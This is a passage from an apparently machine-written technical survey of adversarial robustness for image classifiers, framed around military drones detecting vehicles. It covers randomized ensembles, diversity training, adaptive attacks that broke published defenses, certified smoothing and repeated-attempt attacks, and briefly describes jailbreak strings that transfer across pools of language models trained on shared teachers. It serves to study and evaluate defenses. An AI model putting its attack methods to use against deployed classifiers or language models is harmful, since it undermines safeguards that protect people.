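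The example with three vehicles cannot arise when the adversary can change each pixel by at most ε, the kind of limit that most image benchmarks use. If each pair of the three images can be altered to match, the three values at any pixel differ by at most 2ε. The value halfway between the highest and the lowest is then within ε of all three, so the adversary can turn all three images into the one made of these halfway values.

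Randomizing can still help under that limit if five objects form a ring and the attacker can confuse each one only with its two neighbors. A fixed rule can protect at most two of the five, for a robust accuracy of 40%, while a random rule can reach 50% by classifying each object correctly half the time. The ring needs at least three classes, because neighbors must belong to different classes and two classes cannot alternate around an odd number of objects.

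These results assume a finite list of inputs and a defender who can use any rule. They do not show how often real vehicles form such patterns. Physical disguises may resemble the three-vehicle example more than small pixel changes do, because a frame that makes a truck look like a tank will not usually make it look like a launcher.

### How much an ensemble can gain

A defender with a particular set of networks needs to know whether mixing them is worthwhile. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag answer this exactly for two models. Let r₁ and r₂ be the models' risks under attack, and let q be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either model but not both with the same alteration. An even coin toss between the models has a risk of

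(r₁ + r₂ − q) / 2

The coin toss has a lower risk than the better model only if q is greater than the difference between r₁ and r₂. Otherwise the defender should always use the better model. Suppose the models have risks of 50% and 60%. If q is 16%, the coin toss lowers the risk to 47%. If q is 8%, the coin toss has a risk of 51%, so the first model alone is better.

An uneven mix of two models is never better than both an even mix and the better model alone. Yet earlier tests of Boosted Adversarial Training found that a 90–10 split worked best, another sign that the attack in those tests was too weak.

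For more models, Dbouk and Shanbhag put the risks in order from lowest to highest and prove that no mixture can have a risk below the smallest of

r₁, r₂/2, r₃/3, …, r_M/M

A mixture approaches this limit when few alterations fool more than one model. If no alteration fools more than one of k equally likely models, an attack succeeds at most 1/k of the time. The limit also implies that adding a second model with more than twice the risk of the first cannot help.

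A mixture is also never worse than its worst member. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that combining the networks' outputs into one fixed decision has no such guarantee, even if every network is robust. The two-class theorem shows only that some vote does as well as the mixture, so a defender who chooses the wrong vote may lose robustness.

Their training method, BARRE, also adjusts the probabilities as it adds networks. With two or three networks, it only needs to compare a short list of options, such as using one network alone or giving each an equal chance. With more, it attacks the current mixture, counts how often each network fails, and moves probability away from those that fail most. It repeats this in progressively smaller steps. If the attack always finds the most damaging alteration, the probabilities approach the best ones for those networks on the training images.

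The table compares BARRE on CIFAR-10 with a single hardened network and with a random choice among networks hardened separately. The ensembles had five networks, or four for ResNet-18. All figures are robust accuracy under ARC.

| Network design | One hardened network | Separately hardened networks | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 42.0% | 45.8% | 47.4% |
| MobileNetV1 | 46.2% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
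| ResNet-18 | 48.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% |

Random choice gained 3 to 5 points over a single network, mostly from having several hardened networks. BARRE's training added between 0.3 and 1.6 points. The mathematical limit is much higher. Five ResNet-20 networks that were each as robust as the single one and shared no weaknesses could reach about 88% robust accuracy. The defense doesn't get close to this because attacks transfer too well between networks.

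BARRE's clearest advantage is that it needs less computation. With four networks, its robust accuracy was within 0.1 points of MRBoost's, but it used only a quarter of the computation for each decision, because MRBoost runs all four networks and combines their outputs.

### Computing the probabilities from a table of attacks

A defender can also start with existing defenses that work in very different ways. In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) tested seven defenses on CIFAR-10 against attacks aimed at each defense and each pair of defenses. They recorded every defense's accuracy against every attack in a much larger version of the introductory game's table for models A and B.

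A linear program then finds the best probabilities. Write p_d for the probability of using defense d, and A(d, a) for its accuracy against attack a. The program finds the probabilities that make v as large as possible, subject to

Σ_d p_d · A(d, a) ≥ v for every attack a

where the probabilities add up to 1 and none is negative. The result v is the accuracy that the defender can count on if the enemy uses any attack in the table.

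The next table gives the probabilities for CIFAR-10. A vision transformer is a network that divides an image into patches and compares them. A spiking network passes signals as brief pulses. In "Trash is Treasure", one network alters the image before a second, here a vision transformer, classifies it.

| Defense | Accuracy under its worst attack | Accuracy when the attack targets the hardened vision transformer | Probability of use |
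|---|---|---|---|
| Barrage, 1 transformation | 2.5% | 56.0% | 0% |
| Barrage, 5 transformations | 17.0% | 58.0% | 23.6% |
| Hardened ResNet | 45.0% | 76.0% | 36.5% |
| Hardened vision transformer | 28.5% | 28.5% | 3.5% |
| Spiking network, converted from an ordinary one | 0.0% | 60.5% | 27.0% |
| Spiking network, trained directly | 1.0% | 54.5% | 9.4% |
| Trash is Treasure | 1.5% | 28.0% | 0% |

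The mixture had a robust accuracy of 56.4%, compared with 51.6% for a mixture with equal probabilities and 45% for the best single defense. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder benchmark, the figures were 22.4%, 18.3% and 11%.

The gain over equal probabilities comes from almost eliminating a weakness that two defenses share. If the defender uses all seven defenses equally often, the enemy's best choice is to attack the hardened vision transformer, because the same images also fool Trash is Treasure. Accuracy against that attack is then 51.6%, the average of the table's third column. The linear program's mixture rarely uses the vision transformer and never uses Trash is Treasure, which raises the accuracy to about 64%.

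The tuned mixture uses the converted spiking network with a probability of 27%, even though a direct attack always fools that network. Attacks that fool it usually fail against the other defenses, and attacks on the others often fail against it. A defender who discarded every weak model would lose this benefit. On unaltered images, the tuned mixture was right 86% of the time, compared with 89% for equal probabilities.

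Rathbun and colleagues also report a much larger gain of 37 points over the best single defense. They let several defenses vote, reject any image without a clear winner, and count each rejection as a success for the defender. Counting rejections this way makes sense for a system that can pass doubtful cases to a person. But an enemy who only wants a truck to survive would be satisfied if the drone rejected the truck's image.

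Even the 56.4% is probably too high, because the linear program accounts only for the attacks in the table. None of these attacks targeted more than two defenses at once, and the attacker had to use the same kind of attack on every image. A real attacker with all the models could try every attack on each image and keep the one most likely to succeed, or search for a new alteration that fools three or four of the defenses at once.

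## Ensembles trained to fail in different ways

Random mixtures and voting ensembles both work best when few alterations fool more than one member. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train networks so that an image that fools one does not fool the others.

### How well attacks transfer

Networks trained on the same photographs tend to rely on the same cues. Some cues, such as the outline of a vehicle, remain after a small change to the pixels. Others, called non-robust features, are faint textures that predict the class well in ordinary photographs but that an attacker can overwrite within the limit. Because they predict well, a second network will usually learn many of them too, even if it starts from different random parameters. An alteration that overwrites them then makes both networks misclassify the image.

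Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* and tested them under the same conditions. The attacker could change each pixel of an ImageNet photograph by up to 16 brightness steps, twice the usual limit on CIFAR-10. Most attacks used a single substitute model, ResNet-50, which scans an image with small filters. The table shows the share of attacked images that four other networks misclassified. VGG-16 also uses filters, while Swin and ViT are vision transformers.

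| Target | PGD with momentum, one substitute | PGD with momentum, four substitutes | OPS, one substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57.9% | (used as a substitute) | 98.8% |
| Swin | 28.1% | 65.3% | 96.3% |
| ViT | 14.5% | 32.2% | 90.6% |
| Network with adversarial training | 40.6% | 43.4% | 60.9% |

A low transfer rate does not prove that two networks have different weaknesses, because the attack may simply be poor at transferring. The first column suggests that combining a filter-based network with a transformer could give a defender a lot of protection, but the last column suggests otherwise. OPS, the most successful attack overall, averages the gradient over many random changes to the image, much as expectation over transformation (EOT) does. It fooled ViT on nine images in ten without any access to a transformer.

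The figures in the last row count every wrong answer, whether or not the alteration caused it. This network got about 39% of the images wrong even under the weakest attacks, so the alteration probably didn't cause most of its errors under the weaker attacks.

OPS did much worse when the attacker wanted one particular wrong answer, which is harder to get than any wrong answer at all. In that case it succeeded against ViT only 13% of the time.

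### Training for difference

One method, ADP, encourages networks to disagree about the wrong classes. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give its training objective, which in simplified notation is to minimize

sum of the members' losses − α · H − β · V²

Here H is the entropy of the combined prediction, which is higher when the ensemble spreads its probability over more classes. V measures how differently the members divide their probability among the wrong classes, and α and β weight the two terms.

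Suppose two networks each give a photograph a 90% chance of showing a truck. The first assigns 8% to "tank" and 2% to "launcher", and the second does the reverse. For two networks, V² equals 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between their lists of wrong-class probabilities. Here c is (8 × 2 + 2 × 8)/(8² + 2²) = 0.47, so V² is 0.78. If both networks divided the remaining 10% the same way, V² would be zero.

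This training is meant to make it hard for an attacker to push every member toward the same wrong answer. But V depends only on predictions for training images, and the objective doesn't prevent one alteration from lowering every member's confidence in "truck".

GAL directly trains the members to make the cosine between their gradients as low as possible. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. With two networks, opposite gradients would be ideal for the defender, since any small step that raised one network's loss would lower the other's. Three or more gradients cannot all be opposite to one another. If M gradients have equal length and an average pairwise cosine of c, the squared length of their sum is proportional to M + M(M − 1)c, which cannot be negative. So c is at least −1/(M − 1), which for eight networks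 is about −0.14, close to a right angle.

Putting the networks' decision boundaries at right angles gives an ensemble only modest protection. Suppose M networks have straight, mutually perpendicular boundaries, each at distance d from an image. The nearest point that fools all of them is d√M away. To beat a majority vote of three, the attacker needs to fool only two, which takes a change 1.41 times as large as fooling one. If d is a tenth of the largest change the attacker can make, as it might be for networks without adversarial training, one change can fool 100 networks. Separating the gradients therefore helps mainly when every network is already fairly robust.

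TRS also requires each network to be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes slowly as the input changes. Dbouk and Shanbhag explain that, in the theory behind TRS, low transfer requires both smoothness and dissimilar gradients. Without smoothness, two gradients that point in different directions at the original image may point the same way a short distance from it.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, found that smoother networks are more robust individually but share more adversarial examples, which can weaken an ensemble of them. Zimmer and Karame's results on learning rates are consistent with this. Each layer of a network amplifies some patterns in its input more than others. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's remedy, LOTOS, trains each pair of networks so that their corresponding layers amplify different patterns most.

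DVERGE targets the non-robust features themselves. *DVERGE* (2020) came out of a DARPA program called QED for RML, so the US military has paid for this line of research. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) gives the training loss, which amounts to the following procedure for each network in turn:

1. Take a photograph of, say, a truck and an unrelated photograph of a cat.
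2. Alter the truck photograph slightly, until one of the other networks has nearly the same internal values for it as for the cat.
3. Train the network to classify the altered photograph as a truck.

Each network thus learns to ignore the features that can mislead the others. The procedure resembles adversarial training, except that a network never trains on attacks against itself. It can keep its own non-robust features, as long as the other networks do not share them.

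### The 2020 attacks

Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defenses they examined from leading machine learning conferences, although nearly all had already faced some kind of adaptive attack. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of the three that were ensembles, with the limit on pixel changes measured in brightness steps.

| Ensemble | How its members differ | Original test | New attack |
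|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | Division of probability among wrong classes | 48.4% (limit about 2.5) | 0% (same limit) |
| Error-correcting codes | Each answers a different yes-or-no question | 57% (limit 8) | Under 5% (same limit) |
| EMPIR | Numerical precision | 13.5% (limit about 25) | 1.5% (limit 8) |

The original test of ADP used only 10 steps of PGD, each a tenth of the limit, which was probably too few to find the most damaging alterations. Making the steps three times larger lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. With 50 steps it fell to 20%, and with 250 steps to 10%. Running the attack three times on each image lowered it to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then used a different kind of attack that starts from a heavily altered image that already fools the ensemble and moves along the decision boundary toward the original. This reduced accuracy to zero.

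A clue in the original results was that ADP appeared more robust than a leading adversarially trained network at a limit of about 5 steps (30.4% to 27.8%), although ADP's members had never trained on attacked images.

The second ensemble uses error-correcting codes, an idea from telecommunications. Each network learns to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the picture belongs to one of five listed classes. Every class has its own pattern of correct answers, and the ensemble chooses the class whose pattern is closest to the networks' answers. If every pair of patterns differs in at least five places, the ensemble still chooses the right class when two answers are wrong. This works well for random errors in a radio signal, but an attacker can cause many wrong answers at once.

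Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel by half the full brightness range. They took the drop from higher values as evidence against gradient masking. But such an attacker can turn any image uniformly gray, which leaves a ten-class classifier with about 10% accuracy. The reported accuracy was too high because a chain of logarithms in the code made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing the logarithms and using a different loss lowered accuracy below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes separately, with five random starts for each, lowered it below 5%.

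EMPIR takes a majority vote among one ordinary network and two that store their numbers in only 2 or 4 bits. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD against the average. This attack tries to fool all three networks when two would be enough, but it worked so well that they did not need a better one.

They conclude that ensembles of weak defenses still appear weak. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) similarly found that ensembles whose members each transform the input differently did not provide the expected robustness under adaptive attacks.

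### DVERGE under attack

Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three ResNet-20 networks that DVERGE's designers had trained on CIFAR-10. They first attacked each network separately with PGD and tested the other two on the altered images. Each network withstood about 87% of the attacks built on the others, as DVERGE's designers had intended, but none withstood attacks built on itself.

The researchers then chose one of the three at random for each decision. If the attacker targets only one network, the ensemble should be right about (0 + 87 + 87)/3 = 58% of the time. The averaging attack lowered accuracy to 43.4%, about the same as that of a single network with adversarial training. ARC, which attacks the members in turn and keeps the changes that make more of them wrong, lowered accuracy to 14.9%.

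An accuracy of 14.9% means that, on average, 0.45 of the three networks were right about each attacked image. So all three were wrong on at least 55% of the images. Two or more were right on at most 22%, so their majority vote would have been at most 22% accurate on these images. The tests in pairs didn't reveal this because each attack was designed to fool only one network. To find out whether three networks share a weakness, a tester has to attack all three together.

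The result also depends on which networks the enemy has captured. Suppose a force divides the three networks equally among its drones, one per drone, and the enemy captures only one of the networks. If these figures held for the drones, a pattern built using that network would fool all the drones that use it and 13% of the rest, or 42% overall. An enemy who captured all three networks could fool about 85%, so DVERGE would be useful mainly until then.

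### A network that acts as its own ensemble

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed making an ensemble from a single network by feeding it each image at several resolutions and combining predictions from several of its internal layers. An attacker would have to find a change that works at every resolution and misleads most of the layers.

The defense looked more credible than most because its designers had tested it with AutoAttack and reported robustness that was high but not implausible. The alterations that fooled it also looked meaningful to people, which is common for truly robust networks but unusual for others. This suggested that the attack had found useful gradients and that the network relied on the same features as people do.

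Zhang and colleagues nevertheless found gradient masking in the original tests, and showed in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) that the network is less robust than its designers had claimed. They point out that meaningful alterations suggest the attack works when large changes are allowed, but it can still fail within the much smaller limit that determines robust accuracy. An earlier defense, ME-Net, had also produced interpretable alterations, and adaptive attacks had shown that its robustness was low.

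### Ensembles in 2026

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) compares single detectors and ensembles on network traffic records. Alatawi used eight attack methods to alter malicious records so that one neural network would classify them as normal, then submitted the altered records to the other detectors. The table gives the share that evaded detection.

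| Detector | Altered records that got through |
|---|---|
| Fifteen single detectors, on average | 56% |
| Ensemble, majority vote | 60% |
| Ensemble, averaged probabilities | 55% |
| Ensemble, combined by a further trained model | 52% |
| Single detectors trained on altered records, on average | 25% |
| Ensemble trained on altered records | 3% |

The paper's abstract gives 41% for the first figure, but either way the ordinary ensembles gained little or nothing. Against PGD they let through 98% of the altered records. Alatawi chose their nine members for accuracy on unaltered traffic. Seven were based on decision trees, and another was the network used to build the attacks. LightGBM, one of the tree-based members, was more accurate on a mix of ordinary and altered traffic than the ensembles were on average.

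Diversity contributed little to the result in the last row, because every member of that ensemble is a version of LightGBM. Most of the gain came from training on altered records. A single LightGBM detector trained this way scored 0.95 on an index that combines accuracy with resistance to attack, and the ensemble scored 0.98.

The 3% is also a best case, because the ensemble had trained on the same eight kinds of attack used in the test, and none of the attacks targeted the ensemble itself. Even so, one method got through 27% of the time. Alatawi also directly altered the numbers that summarize each connection, but a real attacker would have to produce traffic with those properties.

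Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, train each member of an ensemble of image classifiers with a different amount of random noise, from half to one and a half times a base level. They argue that members trained with equal noise end up with overlapping decision boundaries, so attacks transfer easily between them. One way they combine the members' predictions is to take the geometric median, the prediction with the smallest total distance to all the others. A few badly fooled members cannot pull the median far from the rest, but it offers no protection once most members are fooled.

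Sadig and colleagues report less transfer between members than in earlier ensembles. They also give a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the ensemble's decision. The guarantee comes from adding noise to the input and counting the answers. It would hold for a single network too, though differences between members can make the guaranteed size larger.

### Counting the attacks that a pool can withstand

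Transfer rates describe models in pairs, while robust accuracy usually describes one model or ensemble. A defender who fields many models also needs to know how many separate attacks an enemy would have to prepare. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, define a measure for this. For a pool of M models and a chosen share of the pool,

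systemic adversarial robustness = (smallest number of attacks that together defeat that share) / M

Suppose a pool has five models. One alteration fools A, B and C, another fools D and E, and no single alteration fools more than three. Fooling all five takes two alterations, so the measure is 2/5. Fooling 60% of the pool takes only one, so the measure for that share is 1/5. A low value means that many models share the same weakness, even if each is hard to fool.

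Finding the smallest number of attacks exactly is impractical for large pools, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate it. They search for one attack that defeats as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest. The estimate is never too low, but it can be too high if the search misses a better attack or chooses attacks in an inefficient order. For a pool of eight models, the order alone could inflate the estimate by a factor of up to 1 + ln 8, or about 3.1.

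They first applied the measure to pools of 20 networks that recognize handwritten digits. The networks in one pool differed only in their random starting parameters. In a second pool they also differed in training data and procedure, and in a third in architecture as well. When the attacker could change each pixel by only 5% of the brightness range, the third pool required substantially more attacks than the others.

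The researchers then further trained the networks in the most varied pool on 240,000 images labeled by a single "teacher" network. The number of attacks needed to defeat 85% of the pool fell considerably, but attacks on individual networks succeeded about as often as before, so testing each network separately would not have revealed the change.

The same thing happened with language models, where an attack is a short string of text that makes a model comply with a harmful request. The table gives the average number of attacks needed to defeat every model in a pool, before and after the models trained on the outputs of one or two teachers.

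| | Eight models from five developers | Six models, five of them from the Qwen family |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| After training on outputs of DeepSeek-R1 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| After further training on outputs of Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8 | 1.7 |

Part of the fall may come from individual models becoming easier to attack. In a third pool, of ten small models, individual robustness fell by 5.3% while the systemic measure for 85% of the pool fell by 15%. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues did not compare these pools with one in which every model had a different teacher, so some of the effect could come from further training in general rather than from sharing a teacher.

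### Buying from several suppliers

A force might buy drones from eight companies partly so that one trick cannot defeat them all. If all the companies start from the same public detector, as van Lier and colleagues did with YOLOv3, the drones may share most of their weaknesses even though their brands and parameters differ. An enemy who captures one drone would then have a good substitute on which to develop attacks against the rest.

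A defense ministry can make this worse without meaning to. Labeled images of enemy vehicles are scarce, so it may give every supplier the same set or use one large model to label footage for all of them. Using one model to label the footage closely resembles the experiment with handwritten digits. None of these measurements come from target detectors, but the mechanism does not depend on what the images show.

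Someone attacking language models can send different text to each one, but a truck can wear only one paint pattern at a time. A particular truck's survival therefore depends more on the largest share of drones that any one pattern can defeat than on the number of patterns needed to defeat them all. If defeating eight suppliers' drones takes four patterns, at least one pattern defeats two or more of them, and it could defeat as many as five.

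A supplier cannot measure either figure, because it does not have its competitors' parameters. The buyer's contracts would have to require access to every model so that the buyer could attack them all together. A requirement for different architectures would be easier to check, but it would be weaker evidence that the models fail differently, because OPS transferred well from a filter-based network to a transformer. Contracts could also require different base models and separately labeled training data, and the buyer could repeat the joint attack whenever a supplier retrains.

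## Noise, voting and repeated attempts

Any measured robust accuracy may fall when a better attack appears, but some defenses come with a certificate, which is a proof that no alteration below a certain size can change the classifier's answer. The best known is randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote among the classifier's answers. Experiments that replaced the random noise with fixed noise suggest that the vote matters more than the randomness.

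### Voting over noisy copies

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) classify many copies of an image, each with fresh noise added to every pixel, and return the most common answer. Defenses that transform the input at random usually classify only one version. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The method can use any classifier, but the classifier usually has to train on noisy images first, or it will get most of the copies wrong.

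Suppose the most common class has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B. No alteration smaller than the following radius can then change the result of the vote:

R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

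Cohen and colleagues derive the formula by finding the classifier that would be easiest to fool, given only that it labels 90% of the noisy copies correctly. This classifier has a straight boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. For 90% of the copies to fall on the correct side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the image, which is a distance of 0.64 when the standard deviation is 0.5. An attacker who moves the image by 0.64 puts it on the boundary, where half the copies fall on the wrong side. Any smaller move leaves the correct class with a majority. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it also covers an attacker who has all the parameters.

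Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates them:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Classify another 100,000 copies and count how many get that class.
3. Calculate a cautious lower bound on p_A, with at most a 0.1% chance that the true value is lower.
4. If the bound is above one half, report the class and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

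### What the certificate covers

The radius is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. A radius of 0.64 covers a change of 163 brightness steps to one pixel, or about 5 steps to each of 1,000 pixels. An ImageNet photograph has about 150,000 color values, and changing all of them by 8 steps moves the image a distance of 12. A distance of 0.64 spread evenly over the whole photograph is less than half a brightness step per value.

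A net over a vehicle is far outside this limit. If it changes 2,000 pixels of a grayscale image by 50 steps each, it moves the image by 8.8, almost 14 times the certified radius. The certificate does not show whether such a net would fool the classifier. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) is part of the research on guarantees for changes such as rotations and deformations. These guarantees require a mathematical description of the possible changes, which is hard to write for everything a crew might hang on a truck.

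The certificate also guarantees only that the answer will not change, not that it is correct. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that a classifier that always gives the same answer is certified at every radius. If 90% of camera frames are empty, a detector that always answers "nothing of interest" would never find a tank but would have 90% certified accuracy at any radius.

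An attacker can also make the system abstain without leaving the certified radius, and an abstention may be enough to protect a truck. Cohen and colleagues explain that an alteration slightly smaller than the radius can bring the top two classes close to an even split, so a vote among a limited number of copies has no clear winner.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the classifier classifies correctly with a certificate at least that large. It has risen considerably since 2019, mainly because defenders now clean up the noisy copies with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, before classifying them.

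The denoised copies still differ from real photographs. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, search for the noise that the diffusion model handles worst and train the classifier on the resulting images. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose a different noise level for each image. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use no noise and instead build a network whose output can never change by more than its input does, so the lead of the winning class directly gives a safe radius.

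The table gives results on ImageNet. Where the defender used different noise levels for different radii, the second column gives a range.

| Method | Accuracy without attack | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 57–67% | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 68–79% | 74% | 64% | 40% |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |
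| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | 41.0% | – | 22.4% | – |

The figures in the second row come from only 100 images, so each could easily be off by 5 points. The network in the last row has two billion parameters and still certifies far fewer images than the best smoothed classifiers, but it needs only one pass per image, and its guarantee doesn't carry smoothing's 0.1% chance of error. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also calculates the radius directly. It treats each class as a bell-shaped distribution in a pretrained network's internal values, and its guarantee weakens as the data depart from that shape.

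Sun and colleagues vary the noise because no single level suits every radius. On CIFAR-10, noise of 0.25 gave 57% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 but none at radius 1.0, while noise of 1.0 gave 32% and 19% at the same radii. Their ImageNet results are less convincing, because an ordinary smoothed classifier with noise of 0.5 did better than their method at every radius they list up to 1.5. It failed only at 2.0, because 10,000 copies cannot certify more than about 1.6 at that noise level even if they all agree.

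Choosing the noise to suit the image also creates a gap in the proof, because an attacker who alters the image may change which noise is chosen. Sun and colleagues close the gap by certifying the choice of noise as well, and report the smaller of the two radii. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) varies the noise from pixel to pixel. Its image-adaptive version fixes the noise at whatever suits the unaltered image. This is mathematically consistent, but a drone receives only the altered image, so it could not determine which noise to use.

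Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph. A drone computer that classifies 30 images a second would take more than five minutes to classify 10,000 copies. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) cut the time by a factor of up to 494 on small computers, including an Nvidia Jetson. They treat the network as roughly linear near each image, so their certificate is only as reliable as that approximation.

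A force could do the certification in a test center and use only a small vote in flight. With 100 noisy copies of each image, Cohen and colleagues' system took 0.15 seconds per image on a desktop graphics card, but it abstained on 12% of ordinary photographs. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

### The same defenses with fixed noise

The smoothed classifier in Cohen and colleagues' theorem is deterministic. It returns the class that would win a vote among infinitely many noisy copies of the image, and a finite random sample of copies only estimates that class.

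In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested whether the randomness contributes anything beyond this. They made a fixed version of the classifier by resetting the random number generator before every decision, so that it added the same noise patterns each time, and attacked both the fixed and random versions with PGD on CIFAR-10. The fixed version was as robust as the random one when each vote used about five or more noisy copies, and Cohen and colleagues had used 100.

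Suppose a classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of an image correctly. A majority vote over five copies is then wrong less than 1% of the time, and a majority vote over 100 is practically never wrong. Almost any set of 100 noise patterns gives the same result, so the defender gains little by hiding which set it drew.

Fixing the noise invalidates the certificate, because an attacker who knows the noise patterns can tailor an alteration to them. PGD gained nothing from this knowledge in the experiment, though a stronger attack might. But fixing the noise also makes the classifier easier to test.

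Lucas and colleagues found almost the same result with a defense that adds noise to an image and then adjusts the image to make it more likely under its model. Random and fixed noise gave nearly identical robustness.

### DiffPure

The results for DiffPure, a defense from 2022, were less clear. DiffPure adds enough noise to an image to drown out any small alteration, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. With one fixed noise pattern, it had 67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. With two patterns used alternately, it had 83%, and with three it did as well as with fully random noise, which gave 88%.

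Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from removing the noise, since the fixed version kept about three quarters of it. But the fixed version still lost 21 points, a large difference, and adding a second pattern recovered 16 of them. This is odd, because an attacker who knows both patterns has almost nothing left to guess. Alternating may only have made the attack less effective, since it could compute a gradient with one pattern before the model switched to the other. An attack using expectation over transformation (EOT), which would average over both patterns at each step, would show how much of the gain was real.

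Other tests suggest that 88% was much too high. DiffPure's designers reported 70.6% on CIFAR-10 using AutoAttack, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a later estimate of 45.8%. *FlowPure* (2025) tested several defenses of this kind with a stronger attack and found that robust accuracy fell to 43% on CIFAR-10 and below 17% on CIFAR-100. Accurate tests are difficult because computing a gradient through the many steps of noise removal takes a lot of memory. According to *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026), randomized defenses that clean up images are particularly vulnerable once the attacker computes the gradients accurately.

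Researchers still disagree about whether these defenses need randomness. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) argues for more randomness and reports that adding it beat DiffPure by about 9 points under PGD. *PurSAMERE* (2026) removes the randomness and reports 69.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who knows everything about the defense, including its random seed. However, that test used approximate gradients, which had earlier made the Barrage look more robust than it was.

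### An attacker who can try again

All these tests treat each image as a single attempt, but a real attacker may be able to submit the same input many times. Lucas and colleagues show that this puts a random classifier at a disadvantage. If the classifier draws fresh noise for each answer and is right about a particular input with probability p, the probability that it is right N times in a row is

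p × p × … × p = p^N

A randomized classifier that is right 95% of the time on an input has a 0.95^20, or 36%, chance of being right 20 times in a row. An attacker who submits the input 20 times therefore has a 64% chance of at least one success, without improving the input or knowing anything about the model.

Suppose an attacker submits each of 100 altered images 20 times to a classifier that draws new random noise on every attempt, and each attempt independently has a 95% chance of being classified correctly. The classifier will get only about 36 of the images right on all 20 attempts. If the noise is fixed instead, the classifier gives the same answer for an image every time, so it gets about 95 of the images right however often the attacker tries.

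Lucas and colleagues measured this effect by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouping the predictions into votes of different sizes. At every vote size they tested, including 100 copies, random smoothing was less robust than fixed smoothing against an attacker who kept trying.

Larger votes reduce the problem. Suppose there are two classes and 60% of an image's noisy copies are classified correctly. A classifier that used one noisy copy per attempt would almost never be right 20 times in a row. A vote of 100 copies is right 97% of the time, and 20 times in a row 58% of the time. A vote of 1,000 is practically always right. The result of a large vote hardly depends on the random draw, so smoothing with one is safe from repeated attempts, but its randomness also adds no secrecy.

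Repetition helps an attacker most when each attempt takes little money or effort and failure has no consequences, as with spam or malware. The closest military case is an attack by many identical drones. If a base's air defense classifies each of 20 drones correctly with probability 95%, using fresh noise each time, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through. If the classifier is fixed and all 20 drones look exactly alike to it, there is a 5% chance that it misses all 20, and otherwise it misses none. On average, one drone gets through in both cases. A defender who must stop every drone should prefer the fixed classifier, while one who can survive a few hits but not 20 should prefer the random one.

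In practice, 20 drones would each arrive at a slightly different angle and in slightly different light, which may change even a fixed classifier's answer. Fixing the noise therefore protects less against repeated attempts in the field than against someone who resubmits the same file.

### A vehicle that must escape every time

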